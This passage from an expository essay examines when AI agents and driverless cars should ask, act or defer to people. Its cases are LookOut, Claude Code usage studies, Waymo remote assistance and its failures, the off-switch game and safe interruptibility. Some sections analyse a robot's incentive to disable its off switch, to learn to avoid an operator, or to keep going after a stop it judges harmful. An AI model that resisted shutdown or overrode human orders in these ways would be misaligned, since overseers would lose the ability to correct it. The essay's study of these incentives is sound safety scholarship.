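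In the Lisbon case, let p be the probability that the agent has found the right ticket. Suppose that buying the right ticket is worth 1, and buying the wrong one is worth −4 because the traveller will have to fight for a refund. Asking her first is worth 0.8, since she gets the right ticket in the end but has to stop what she is doing. The expected value of buying without asking is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

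This is higher than 0.8 only if p is above 0.96. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore ask, because buying would probably be right but has an expected value of only 0.5.

Now suppose she is on a long flight and can't answer for six hours, by which time the fare may be gone. If the delay cuts the value of asking to 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.84, so an agent that is still 90% sure should buy without asking.

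Doing nothing doesn't help a traveller who wants a ticket, but it was often the right choice for LookOut because many emails have nothing to do with meetings. Suppose p is now the probability that the user wants an appointment, and the other values stay the same. If leaving the user alone is worth 1 when they don't want an appointment and 0 when they do, its expected value is 1 − p. LookOut should then choose as follows.

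| Value of asking | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | p below 0.20 | p from 0.20 to 0.96 | p above 0.96 |
| 0.2 | p below 0.80 | p from 0.80 to 0.84 | p above 0.84 |
| 0.1 | p below 0.83 | never | p above 0.83 |

So when questions become slow or irritating, a machine in LookOut's position should do nothing in most of the range where it used to ask, and act without asking in only a small part of it.

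The other values change with the situation too. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting, and less annoying on a large screen, which lowers it. A user in a hurry loses more if LookOut fails to help, so the threshold should fall. Horvitz found that people wanted more time before an offer of help when the message was longer, so LookOut waited longer before offering. If the user didn't reply to a question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

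A machine can also do less than the full task. When LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. The Lisbon agent might put a free hold on a seat. If holding the wrong seat loses only 0.5 and holding the right one is still worth about 1, the threshold falls from 0.96 to about 0.87.

All these numbers are invented, and a real agent would have trouble finding better ones. Horvitz let users set the values themselves or choose the two thresholds directly.

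The rule also depends on the machine's confidence being accurate. Suppose the agent is 97% confident in its tickets but right only 80% of the time. It will buy without asking, for an average value of 5 × 0.8 − 4 = 0, when asking would have been worth 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would help in this case, but the agent cannot detect that this change is needed. A person has to notice the mistakes and step in, which is one reason Horvitz wanted users to be able to start or stop the service easily by hand.

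### Who stops a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people and Claude Code each take the initiative in ordinary work. It also finds that experienced users shift from approving each step to steering. Automatic approval of all actions rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among people with 750 sessions, and interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%.

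Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. These were the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
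| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
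| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In the largest group of interruptions, the user knew something that Claude Code needed and might have shared it earlier if asked. But the agent could have asked only if it had detected that something was missing. Changes to the requirements were fairly rare, although much of the research on interruption concentrates on them.

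The study has several limits. Claude classified the sessions, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers couldn't read them to check its work. The data come from one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software, where they can often catch a mistake by running a test. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the shift towards automatic approval may just be people changing a setting. People who reach 750 sessions are unlikely to be typical of those who start.

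The study's main limitation is that it counts stops without measuring whether they came at the right moment. Anthropic acknowledges that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary. An agent that often asks about small things but never about its worst mistakes would score quite well on this measure.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This drop is not directly comparable with the rise in interruptions among experienced users, which comes from comparing customers with different amounts of experience. The staff figures track one company over several months in which the product improved.

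Each unnecessary question makes later ones less useful, an effect that Horvitz's simplest calculation leaves out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. If the traveller approves a ticket without reading the details, she runs the same risk as if the agent had bought it without asking, and she has also wasted time.

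Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each prompt led to around ten actions, with about five for people Claude rated as novices at the task and twelve for those it rated as experts.

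Experts also did better in sessions that ran into trouble, reaching a verified success in 15% of them, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. It makes sense that people intervene more usefully in a subject they know. But Claude identified experts partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so part of the link between expertise and good steering comes from the definition. The study didn't repeat the earlier counts of interruptions and automatic approvals.

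### A car that asks for advice

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, employs remote assistants to advise its cars, so the cost of a car's question includes the wages of whoever answers it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the arrangement to phoning a friend.

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish. Waymo leaves the initiative to the car. Its assistants don't monitor the cars, so they see a problem only if a car sends a request.

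In February 2026 Waymo described how its cars request help from human assistants in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently continue. The system passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The simplest questions are whether anyone is in the car and whether it is clean. A harder one is how to get around an obstacle, which the assistant can answer by suggesting a path.

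The assistant can't steer or brake, and the car can reject the suggestion or wait. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. The one partial exception to the ban on remote driving is that a specially trained assistant can make a car creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph if it has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder. Waymo said it had never used this outside training.

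The car keeps working on the problem while a request is open, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. In Horvitz's account, by contrast, the machine either acts or asks. A car that asks early loses almost nothing if it later withdraws the request, and if it does need help, the help is already on its way. But a very low threshold for asking produces many requests, and each one that reaches an assistant takes some of their time.

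The design also has to allow for the person not answering. After detecting a collision, a Waymo car asks an assistant to confirm it, but pulls over whether or not it gets an answer. Aurora's trucks likewise make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody responds. LookOut could disappear when its user was busy, but a car waiting at a junction still blocks traffic.

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Those vehicles gave over 400,000 rides a week. Roughly half the assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Only staff in the United States handled collisions and dealt with the police.

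Waymo reported a median one-way signal delay between car and assistant of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. It said an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant needs to look and reply.

### What the companies wouldn't tell Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. He asked how often their cars requested help and how often the answer changed what the car was going to do. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene.

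Waymo called these figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also withheld its internal manuals, its rules on how many cars an assistant may cover, and details of any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part. May Mobility argued that companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead people. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but without the total number of interactions, this doesn't show whether its cars now request help less often.

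Waymo's published figures set only a very loose upper limit on how often its cars ask for help. Its fleet drives over four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles an hour for each assistant on duty. If a request takes 30 seconds, which is a guess, assistants working nonstop could answer one for every three miles driven. The real rate is presumably far lower.

Markey thinks frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims about how autonomous their cars are. Waymo argues that the raw number doesn't matter, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. Horvitz's rule partly supports both. A car that often requests help might be poor at driving or good at detecting uncertainty, and a car that never requests help might be overconfident. To tell these apart, an outsider would need the number of requests, the share in which the answer changed the car's plan, and the mistakes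 the car made without requesting help. In any case, the number of requests matters for judging whether a company has enough staff.

The companies were more open about signal delays, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. May Mobility's delay was usually 100 to 140 milliseconds and 500 at worst. Nuro reported 200, and Zoox's worst case was 333. At Motional, a signal took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to come back. Markey's office is right that an assistant might be looking at a scene that has already changed, and that no federal standard defines a safe delay. The delay matters most for remote driving, which Tesla allows at up to 10 mph. It matters less if the car checks the advice against its own sensors before moving, though a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after getting wrong information from an assistant.

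Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Edward J. Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for signal delays, where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need and what companies must report.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but that requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed and some cars waited in already jammed streets. Waymo eventually suspended its service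 and told the cars to pull over.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Two minutes is hundreds of times longer than the 250 milliseconds a signal takes to travel from the Philippines, so moving every remote assistant to the United States would have done little for these cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the same count of stoppages rather than a count of separate cars, since one car can stall several times.

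SFCTA says people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Waymo had described this to state regulators as a "small number of instances", Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January.

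A modest increase in requests can turn a very short queue into a very long one. Suppose 20 assistants answer questions about dead traffic lights and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 50, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes.

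Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. The order in which staff answered the robotaxis mattered because some were blocking others, and freeing one might do nothing until the car in front of it could move. Smith was speculating, and he also considered that the wireless network might have failed or that the cars might have rejected the advice they got. Waymo's later account of a backlog best fits his suggestion about the queue, though it doesn't show how well Waymo handled the requests.

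With the values from the Lisbon example, a car that is 90% sure it can cross should ask when the answer will come in seconds. Once the queue has cut the value of asking from 0.8 to 0.2, the car should go without asking. If its threshold stays at 0.96, it will keep asking however long the queue gets. Waymo hasn't published how its cars decide, but it said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adjusting them to its current fleet size.

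Each question also delays everyone behind it in the queue, and a car that optimizes only for its own trip would not account for this. If a request is worth 0.8 to the car but the delay causes the others a total loss of 0.3, its net value is 0.5 and the threshold should be 0.90. During a blackout the loss to others could be much higher, because the waiting car may be blocking a bus.

However, −4 is far too mild a penalty for driving into a junction at the wrong moment. If a wrong move is worth −100, lowering the value of asking from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the confidence threshold only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Even if waiting is so harmful that asking is worth −1, the car should still cross only if its confidence is at least 98%. A long queue is therefore a poor reason to let an uncertain car go. It would be better to reduce the car's uncertainty or have it wait somewhere else. Asking from the side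 of the road does much less harm than asking from the middle of a junction, and Smith has argued for years that the technical standard for a safe stop should set a minimum requirement for where a car may end up.

Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, who blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems largely right, since asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. But the number of requests depended on the software's threshold for asking as well as on the weather, traffic and power supply, so the company could have adjusted either its staffing or the threshold.

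Waymo mainly worked on the cars' confidence. It began sending them information about power cuts so that they could identify why a light was dead. Wang reported that Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at a March 2026 hearing that in a regional outage the cars would no longer need to contact an assistant about dark signals. People now take the initiative, and one message can replace separate requests from hundreds of cars. According to SFCTA, the company also gave its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

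At the hearing, Waymo wouldn't say when it would have more capacity to respond or how many assistants it had per vehicle, although figures it had published two weeks earlier give a worldwide average for the latter.

A message to the whole fleet can also cause every car to make the same mistake. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that confidently treated those junctions as four-way stops would be wrong. Manually controlled junctions were one reason for a recall of Waymo's robotaxis in November 2026, Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

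The new system also helps only with the kind of event Waymo has prepared for. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Information about power cuts did not help in that situation. Later that month, ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had asked California for statewide standards on how driverless cars should operate during emergencies and major events.

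## Deference: whether the machine should follow the person

Once a person has answered a machine's question or stepped in uninvited, the machine has to decide how much weight to give their input. People make mistakes too, and some of those who give a machine orders have no right to do so, so following them every time has risks.

How much harm a machine does by following a mistaken person depends on whether the person stops it or gives it a new instruction. If the traveller wrongly stops the Lisbon agent, she loses some time and perhaps a good fare. If she misreads her calendar and tells it to book Wednesday's flight, she pays for a ticket and misses the conference. A stop usually limits the damage because the machine does nothing further, while a new instruction can be as harmful as anything the machine might have done on its own. A machine therefore needs a much better reason to resist a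 stop than to question an instruction. The best-known analysis of deference deals only with stops.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions that would give a robot a reason to leave the switch alone.

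In their game, a robot is considering one action. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise.

| Robot's move | Person's reply | Value if the action is good | Value if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | None | +10 | −10 |
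| Propose and wait | Allow | +10 | −10 |
| Propose and wait | Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | None | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot should wait. The extra 4 comes from the bad actions she prevents.

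The argument depends on several premises. The robot's only aim is to benefit the person. It is unsure what the action is worth to her, and she can't remove that uncertainty in advance by writing down everything she wants. She knows whether this particular action is good and decides accordingly. Waiting loses no value, and being switched off has a value of exactly 0.

The premise that her choice depends on the action's value is essential. Suppose she allowed 80% of actions regardless of merit. Waiting would be worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, less than the 2 from acting at once. A robot that expects her to use the off switch at random never gains by letting her control it.

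With a perfect judge, however, even a very confident robot has a reason to wait. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. Waiting has no advantage only when the robot is completely certain, and even then it loses nothing by waiting.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gets it wrong at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

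0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The limit gets much stricter as the robot becomes more confident.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | e is below 0.40 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10e | e is below 0.20 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | e is below 0.05 |

When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should defer only to people who make fewer mistakes than it does. This is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to keep control of very capable machines, because a machine that is nearly always right would have little reason to defer to anybody.

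A possible loss much larger than the possible gain can justify deferring to a person who is considerably less reliable than the machine. If an action has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, acting has an expected value of 4.5, and waiting for a person who errs with probability e has an expected value of 9.5 − 14.5e. The robot should therefore defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

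Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear, and the child is in no position to judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. For less extreme cases, they assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If an action is worth U, the person allows it with probability

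1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A larger β means a worse judge. With β = 5, she allows an action worth 10 about 88% of the time, but an action worth 1 only 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

They then prove a formula for the robot's incentive to wait, assuming that its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

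Uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait for a person's decision, but only if her decisions respond to what the action is worth. Responsiveness is how much more likely she is, on average, to allow the action as it gets better. The robot's willingness to wait also depends on what it would expect to lose if she overruled it for no reason.

### When the machine's estimates are wrong

An overconfident robot will defer too rarely, just as an overconfident agent asks too few questions. Suppose a right action is worth 10, a wrong one −10, and one the person blocks 0. The robot is 95% sure of its actions but right only 60% of the time, and the person errs 20% of the time when deciding whether to block them. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting for the person's decision is worth 7.5, so it acts. At its true accuracy, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 4.

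A robot can also misjudge the person. Suppose a robot is correctly 60% sure that its action is right, and its supervisor errs 10% of the time. After a few odd clicks, the robot estimates the supervisor's error rate at 50%. It therefore values waiting at 1 and acts, although waiting was worth 5.

A robot does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when its designer makes it very unsure of everything, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain defers so much that it is of little use.

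The robot in the game can also learn about the action only from the person's decision. If it could learn another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. It applies to most real agents, which can read a user's old emails or search the web.

### Obedience over many orders

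The off-switch game has a single decision. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered a person who gives a robot a series of orders, each of which the robot can follow or do something else instead. The orders are also the robot's only evidence of what the person wants, much like the pushes on a robot's arm. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever best fits that estimate.

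If the person never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys. If she does make mistakes, a robot that infers her preferences correctly can do better than one that obeys, because it can average out her mistakes. After nine orders for the cheapest flight and one for a flight costing three times as much, it might reasonably infer that the last order was probably a mistake. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants. In the long run it follows only the orders that are best for her.

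All of this assumes that the robot's model of her is right. Milli and colleagues show how a wrong model could lead the robot to refuse even the first order. Suppose the robot scores hotels only by a weighted sum of price and distance from the venue, and one hotel is exactly halfway between two others on both measures. Its score is always the average of the other two, so it can never beat both, whatever the weights. If the traveller orders that hotel, the robot concludes that she has made a mistake. But she may have picked it because a friend lives next door, which the robot's model doesn't take into account.

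In the simulations, a robot that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to at first, but eventually did as well as one with the right features. So when it is unclear which features matter, it is better to include extra ones that might explain an order than to risk leaving out relevant ones.

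Whether a robot follows orders also depends on how it estimates preferences. The theoretically optimal method starts from prior beliefs about what people want, and these can outweigh an order. A simpler method picks the preferences that make the orders seen so far most likely. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot using the simpler method follows the first order whenever any preference-inferring robot would. Its actions also stay the same if it misjudges how error-prone the person is, because that mistake rescales all its preference weights equally and doesn't change how it ranks the options.

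They used this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks how often its model can explain them. If too many seem inexplicable, it concludes that the model is faulty, rather than the orders, and goes on obeying. In simulation, this improved the results of robots with missing features without making the others worse.

These experiments modelled people as equations with fixed preferences. Each order was independent of the one before, so mistakes could not compound. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. Their simulations support erring toward obedience when obeying a wrong order does about as much harm as refusing a right one, but not when an order could kill someone.

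### A stop that teaches nothing

A machine that accepts every stop may still learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose a warehouse robot learns by reinforcement and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a shelf through a corridor, or 7 for taking a longer route. An operator in the corridor stops the robot on half its trips there and sends it back, so those trips get no reward. If the robot averages its rewards, it learns to value the corridor at 5 and switches to the longer route. It has then learned to avoid the operator without disabling a stop switch.

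Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, try to keep an agent from learning to avoid or seek interruptions. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if the behaviour it eventually learns is as good as it would have been without interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on one detail of how it learns. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, both estimate the value of a step by adding the immediate reward to the value of what comes next. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, they aim for these values:

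Sarsa: reward + value of the next action the agent actually takes

Q-learning: reward + value of the best next action available

When the operator turns the robot back, Sarsa counts the forced retreat, so its estimate for entering the corridor falls towards 5. Q-learning counts what the robot could have earned by carrying on, so its estimate stays at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a small change, which is to use the action the agent would have chosen without the operator. People can't interrupt too often, because the robot still has to get through the corridor often enough to learn what it is worth.

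In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky describes how the idea would work for another kind of learner. After an interruption, the agent updates as if it had received exactly the reward it expected, so the interruption counts as neither good nor bad.

Safe interruptibility is almost the opposite of treating a correction as evidence. If the operator stops the robot because the corridor floor is wet, the robot ought to learn something about the floor, but a safely interruptible robot will keep going back. One solution might be for the operator to report the reason separately, so that the wet floor lowers the value of the corridor but the stop itself doesn't.

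Safe interruptibility also concerns only what an agent learns from being interrupted. A language-model agent that has never been interrupted could still infer from its instructions that a stop would prevent it from finishing a task. For such an agent, training that prevents interruptions from changing its preferences is useful but clearly not enough.

### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, acted on a person's wrong answer to its question. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings on 3 March. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the events as follows.

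At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The Waymo car, which had nobody in it, was coming the other way on the undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

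In the terms of the off-switch game, the car proposed a bad action and waited, and the person allowed it. The car's first decision was right, and it would have done better to stay where it was without asking anyone. The main complaints about remote assistance, that assistants work overseas and that the signal is delayed, don't fit this case well. The assistant was in the United States, and a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters when the bus is parked and the car is stationary.

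The wording of the question may have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. A person answering quickly has to check two things but can give only one answer. But the NTSB hasn't established why the assistant answered as they did.

Five weeks after the incident, Waymo stated that its assistants "provide advice which the system can decide to use or reject." The NTSB's account is consistent with this, in that the assistant didn't drive the car and the car's software made the final decision to move. But it is unclear whether the software could realistically have rejected this answer. It can check a suggested path against its sensors, but it is much harder for it to check a fact it requested because its own assessment was uncertain.

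Even so, the software could have weighed the answer against its own estimate. Suppose it meets 1,000 buses that it considers 90% likely to have active signals, and that assistants are wrong 5% of the time. Assistants would wrongly say "No" to 45 of the 900 active buses and rightly say "No" to 95 of the 100 inactive ones. A "No" still leaves a 32% chance (45 in 140) that children are getting on the bus. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when that chance is below about 1%.

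These numbers are invented, and the car may have been much less sure than 90%. It may also have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the signals were off. If it started at 50%, one "No" would bring the chance down to 5%, which is still too high. If it started at 90%, a second assistant who independently agreed would bring the chance down to 2.4%, though two people watching the same video may well make the same mistake. Waiting for the bus to leave would often be the simplest solution.

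To tell whether Waymo's cars can reject this kind of advice, investigators would need the car's estimate before and after the answer. They would also need to know how often cars have stayed put after a "No", because if cars never do, the answer is effectively an order.

The incident was one of many. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that school officials in Austin counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses. In December 2025, Waymo had told regulators it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but the incidents continued. Human error can't explain all of these cases, since the NTSB describes a remote assistant's answer in only one of them. The agency hasn't determined a probable cause, and Koopman expected in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months.

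### Control first, and the right to refuse

A designer can also make deference a rule instead of leaving it to the machine's calculations. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft released for consultation in September 2026, takes this approach for the company's own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* in THE Journal. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

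The main advantage of a rule that the machine always defers is that it also covers an overconfident machine. Suppose a machine is 95% sure of its actions and the person errs 10% of the time. If the machine's confidence is justified, deferring is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so the rule loses 0.5 per decision. If the machine is really right only 60% of the time, deferring is worth 5 and acting is worth 2, so the rule gains 3. Always deferring is therefore better on average if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the machine is this overconfident. That condition seems fairly easy to meet with current systems.

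A machine can be required to accept shutdown without being required to follow every instruction. Milli and colleagues give the example of a car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. The mathematics can handle the child's mistake because obeying would be bad for the child.

In both the off-switch game and the analysis of obedience, the robot's only aim is to benefit the person in charge, so neither deals with instructions that harm other people. Someone who wants to use a robot to rob a neighbour may be an excellent judge of his own interests, and Milli and colleagues' proof implies that the ideal robot would then obey him completely. A refusal is justified only if the robot's aims include other people's interests. Researchers have discussed such robots since at least the 1990s, and *When Robots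 Say No* (2025) offers a benchmark for ethical disobedience.

A machine can be allowed to refuse harmful instructions and still be required to stop whenever it is told to, because refusing and stopping both mean doing less. A model can decline to write malicious software and still shut down on request. The danger comes when a machine treats permission to refuse instructions as permission to resist being stopped, for example by continuing a task because it judges the order to stop to be harmful.

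The combination works less well when doing nothing is dangerous. A driverless car stopped in front of a fire engine does harm by staying there, so an order to move may be very important. The car needs to follow that order quickly when it comes from a firefighter, but apply much more scrutiny when it comes from a stranger in a yellow vest.

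## Context awareness: what a system would have to notice

A driverless car that should obey a firefighter but question a stranger in a yellow vest needs more than the vest to tell them apart. It might need to notice the fire engine parked nearby, or that other drivers are doing what the person tells them. Researchers call such facts context, but disagree about whether a designer can list the relevant ones in advance.

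### Information, or something people produce

*Understanding and Using Context* (Dey, 2001) gives the standard definition of context, which is any information that helps to characterise the situation of an entity. An entity is a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application, including the user and the application themselves. A system is context-aware if it uses context to provide information or services relevant to the user's task.

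Earlier definitions mostly gave examples, such as the user's location and who was nearby. Dey's definition is broad enough to cover the passport queue at Lisbon airport, but it doesn't explain how to decide what is "relevant". The queue matters only because the traveller's flight lands shortly before her conference opens. Dey thought that location, identity, time and activity were usually the most important kinds of context in practice, so a designer can start with those.

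Paul Dourish objected to this approach in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004). He argued that computer scientists were treating context as a stable set of facts, separate from activity, that a designer could identify beforehand. In his view, people make something into context through what they are doing. A patrol car in the next lane is background until it starts to weave, and then it is the most important thing on the road. Dourish suggested that systems should show more of their own activity so that people can work out for themselves what it means.

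The classic illustration comes from *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people struggling with a photocopier. Its help system asked what the user wanted to do, chose a plan for it and displayed one instruction at a time. People used the copier in pairs, so they discussed their problems aloud. Suchman's transcripts put everything they said and did beside the small part of it that the machine could detect, such as a button press or an opened cover.

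The help system interpreted whatever it detected as a step in its plan. If users misunderstood an instruction but did something that was a valid step in some procedure, the machine continued as if nothing had gone wrong, and the problem appeared only later. Repeated instructions also caused confusion. A repeated instruction from a person usually means that the first attempt failed, but one from the copier could also mean that the users should do the same thing with the next page.

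A colleague standing beside them would have heard "we already did that" and stepped in. A modern copier with a microphone could pick up those words too, but it would still have to work out which of the two meanings had confused them.

### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, described a related idea, situation awareness, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). It has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. Two hard cases for a driverless car show how the levels differ.

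| Level | An officer waves traffic through a red light | Police hold back traffic with a rolling road block |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The light is red, and a person in the junction is moving one arm | A patrol car with its lights on is weaving across every lane |
| Comprehension | The officer's signals replace the traffic light for now | The empty road ahead is closed |
| Projection | Cross traffic will wait as long as the officer holds it | Any gap beside the patrol car will close, and there may be people on the road beyond |

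Situation awareness is about tracking a changing scene, whereas context awareness is about using the facts that bear on a decision, many of which hardly change. A car could track the patrol car to the nearest centimetre and still try to pass it, because it hasn't used the fact that police can close a road. Conversely, the Lisbon agent might have all the traveller's preferences but fail to detect that the airline has just cancelled her flight.

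Endsley also separated awareness from the decision that follows it. A Waymo recall from May 2026 could involve a failure of either. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and then slow down without stopping. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the federal agency to which manufacturers report recalls.) The cars had perceived the water, but either the software didn't predict that they might lose control in it, or it gave that prediction too little weight.

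### Waymo and the closed lanes

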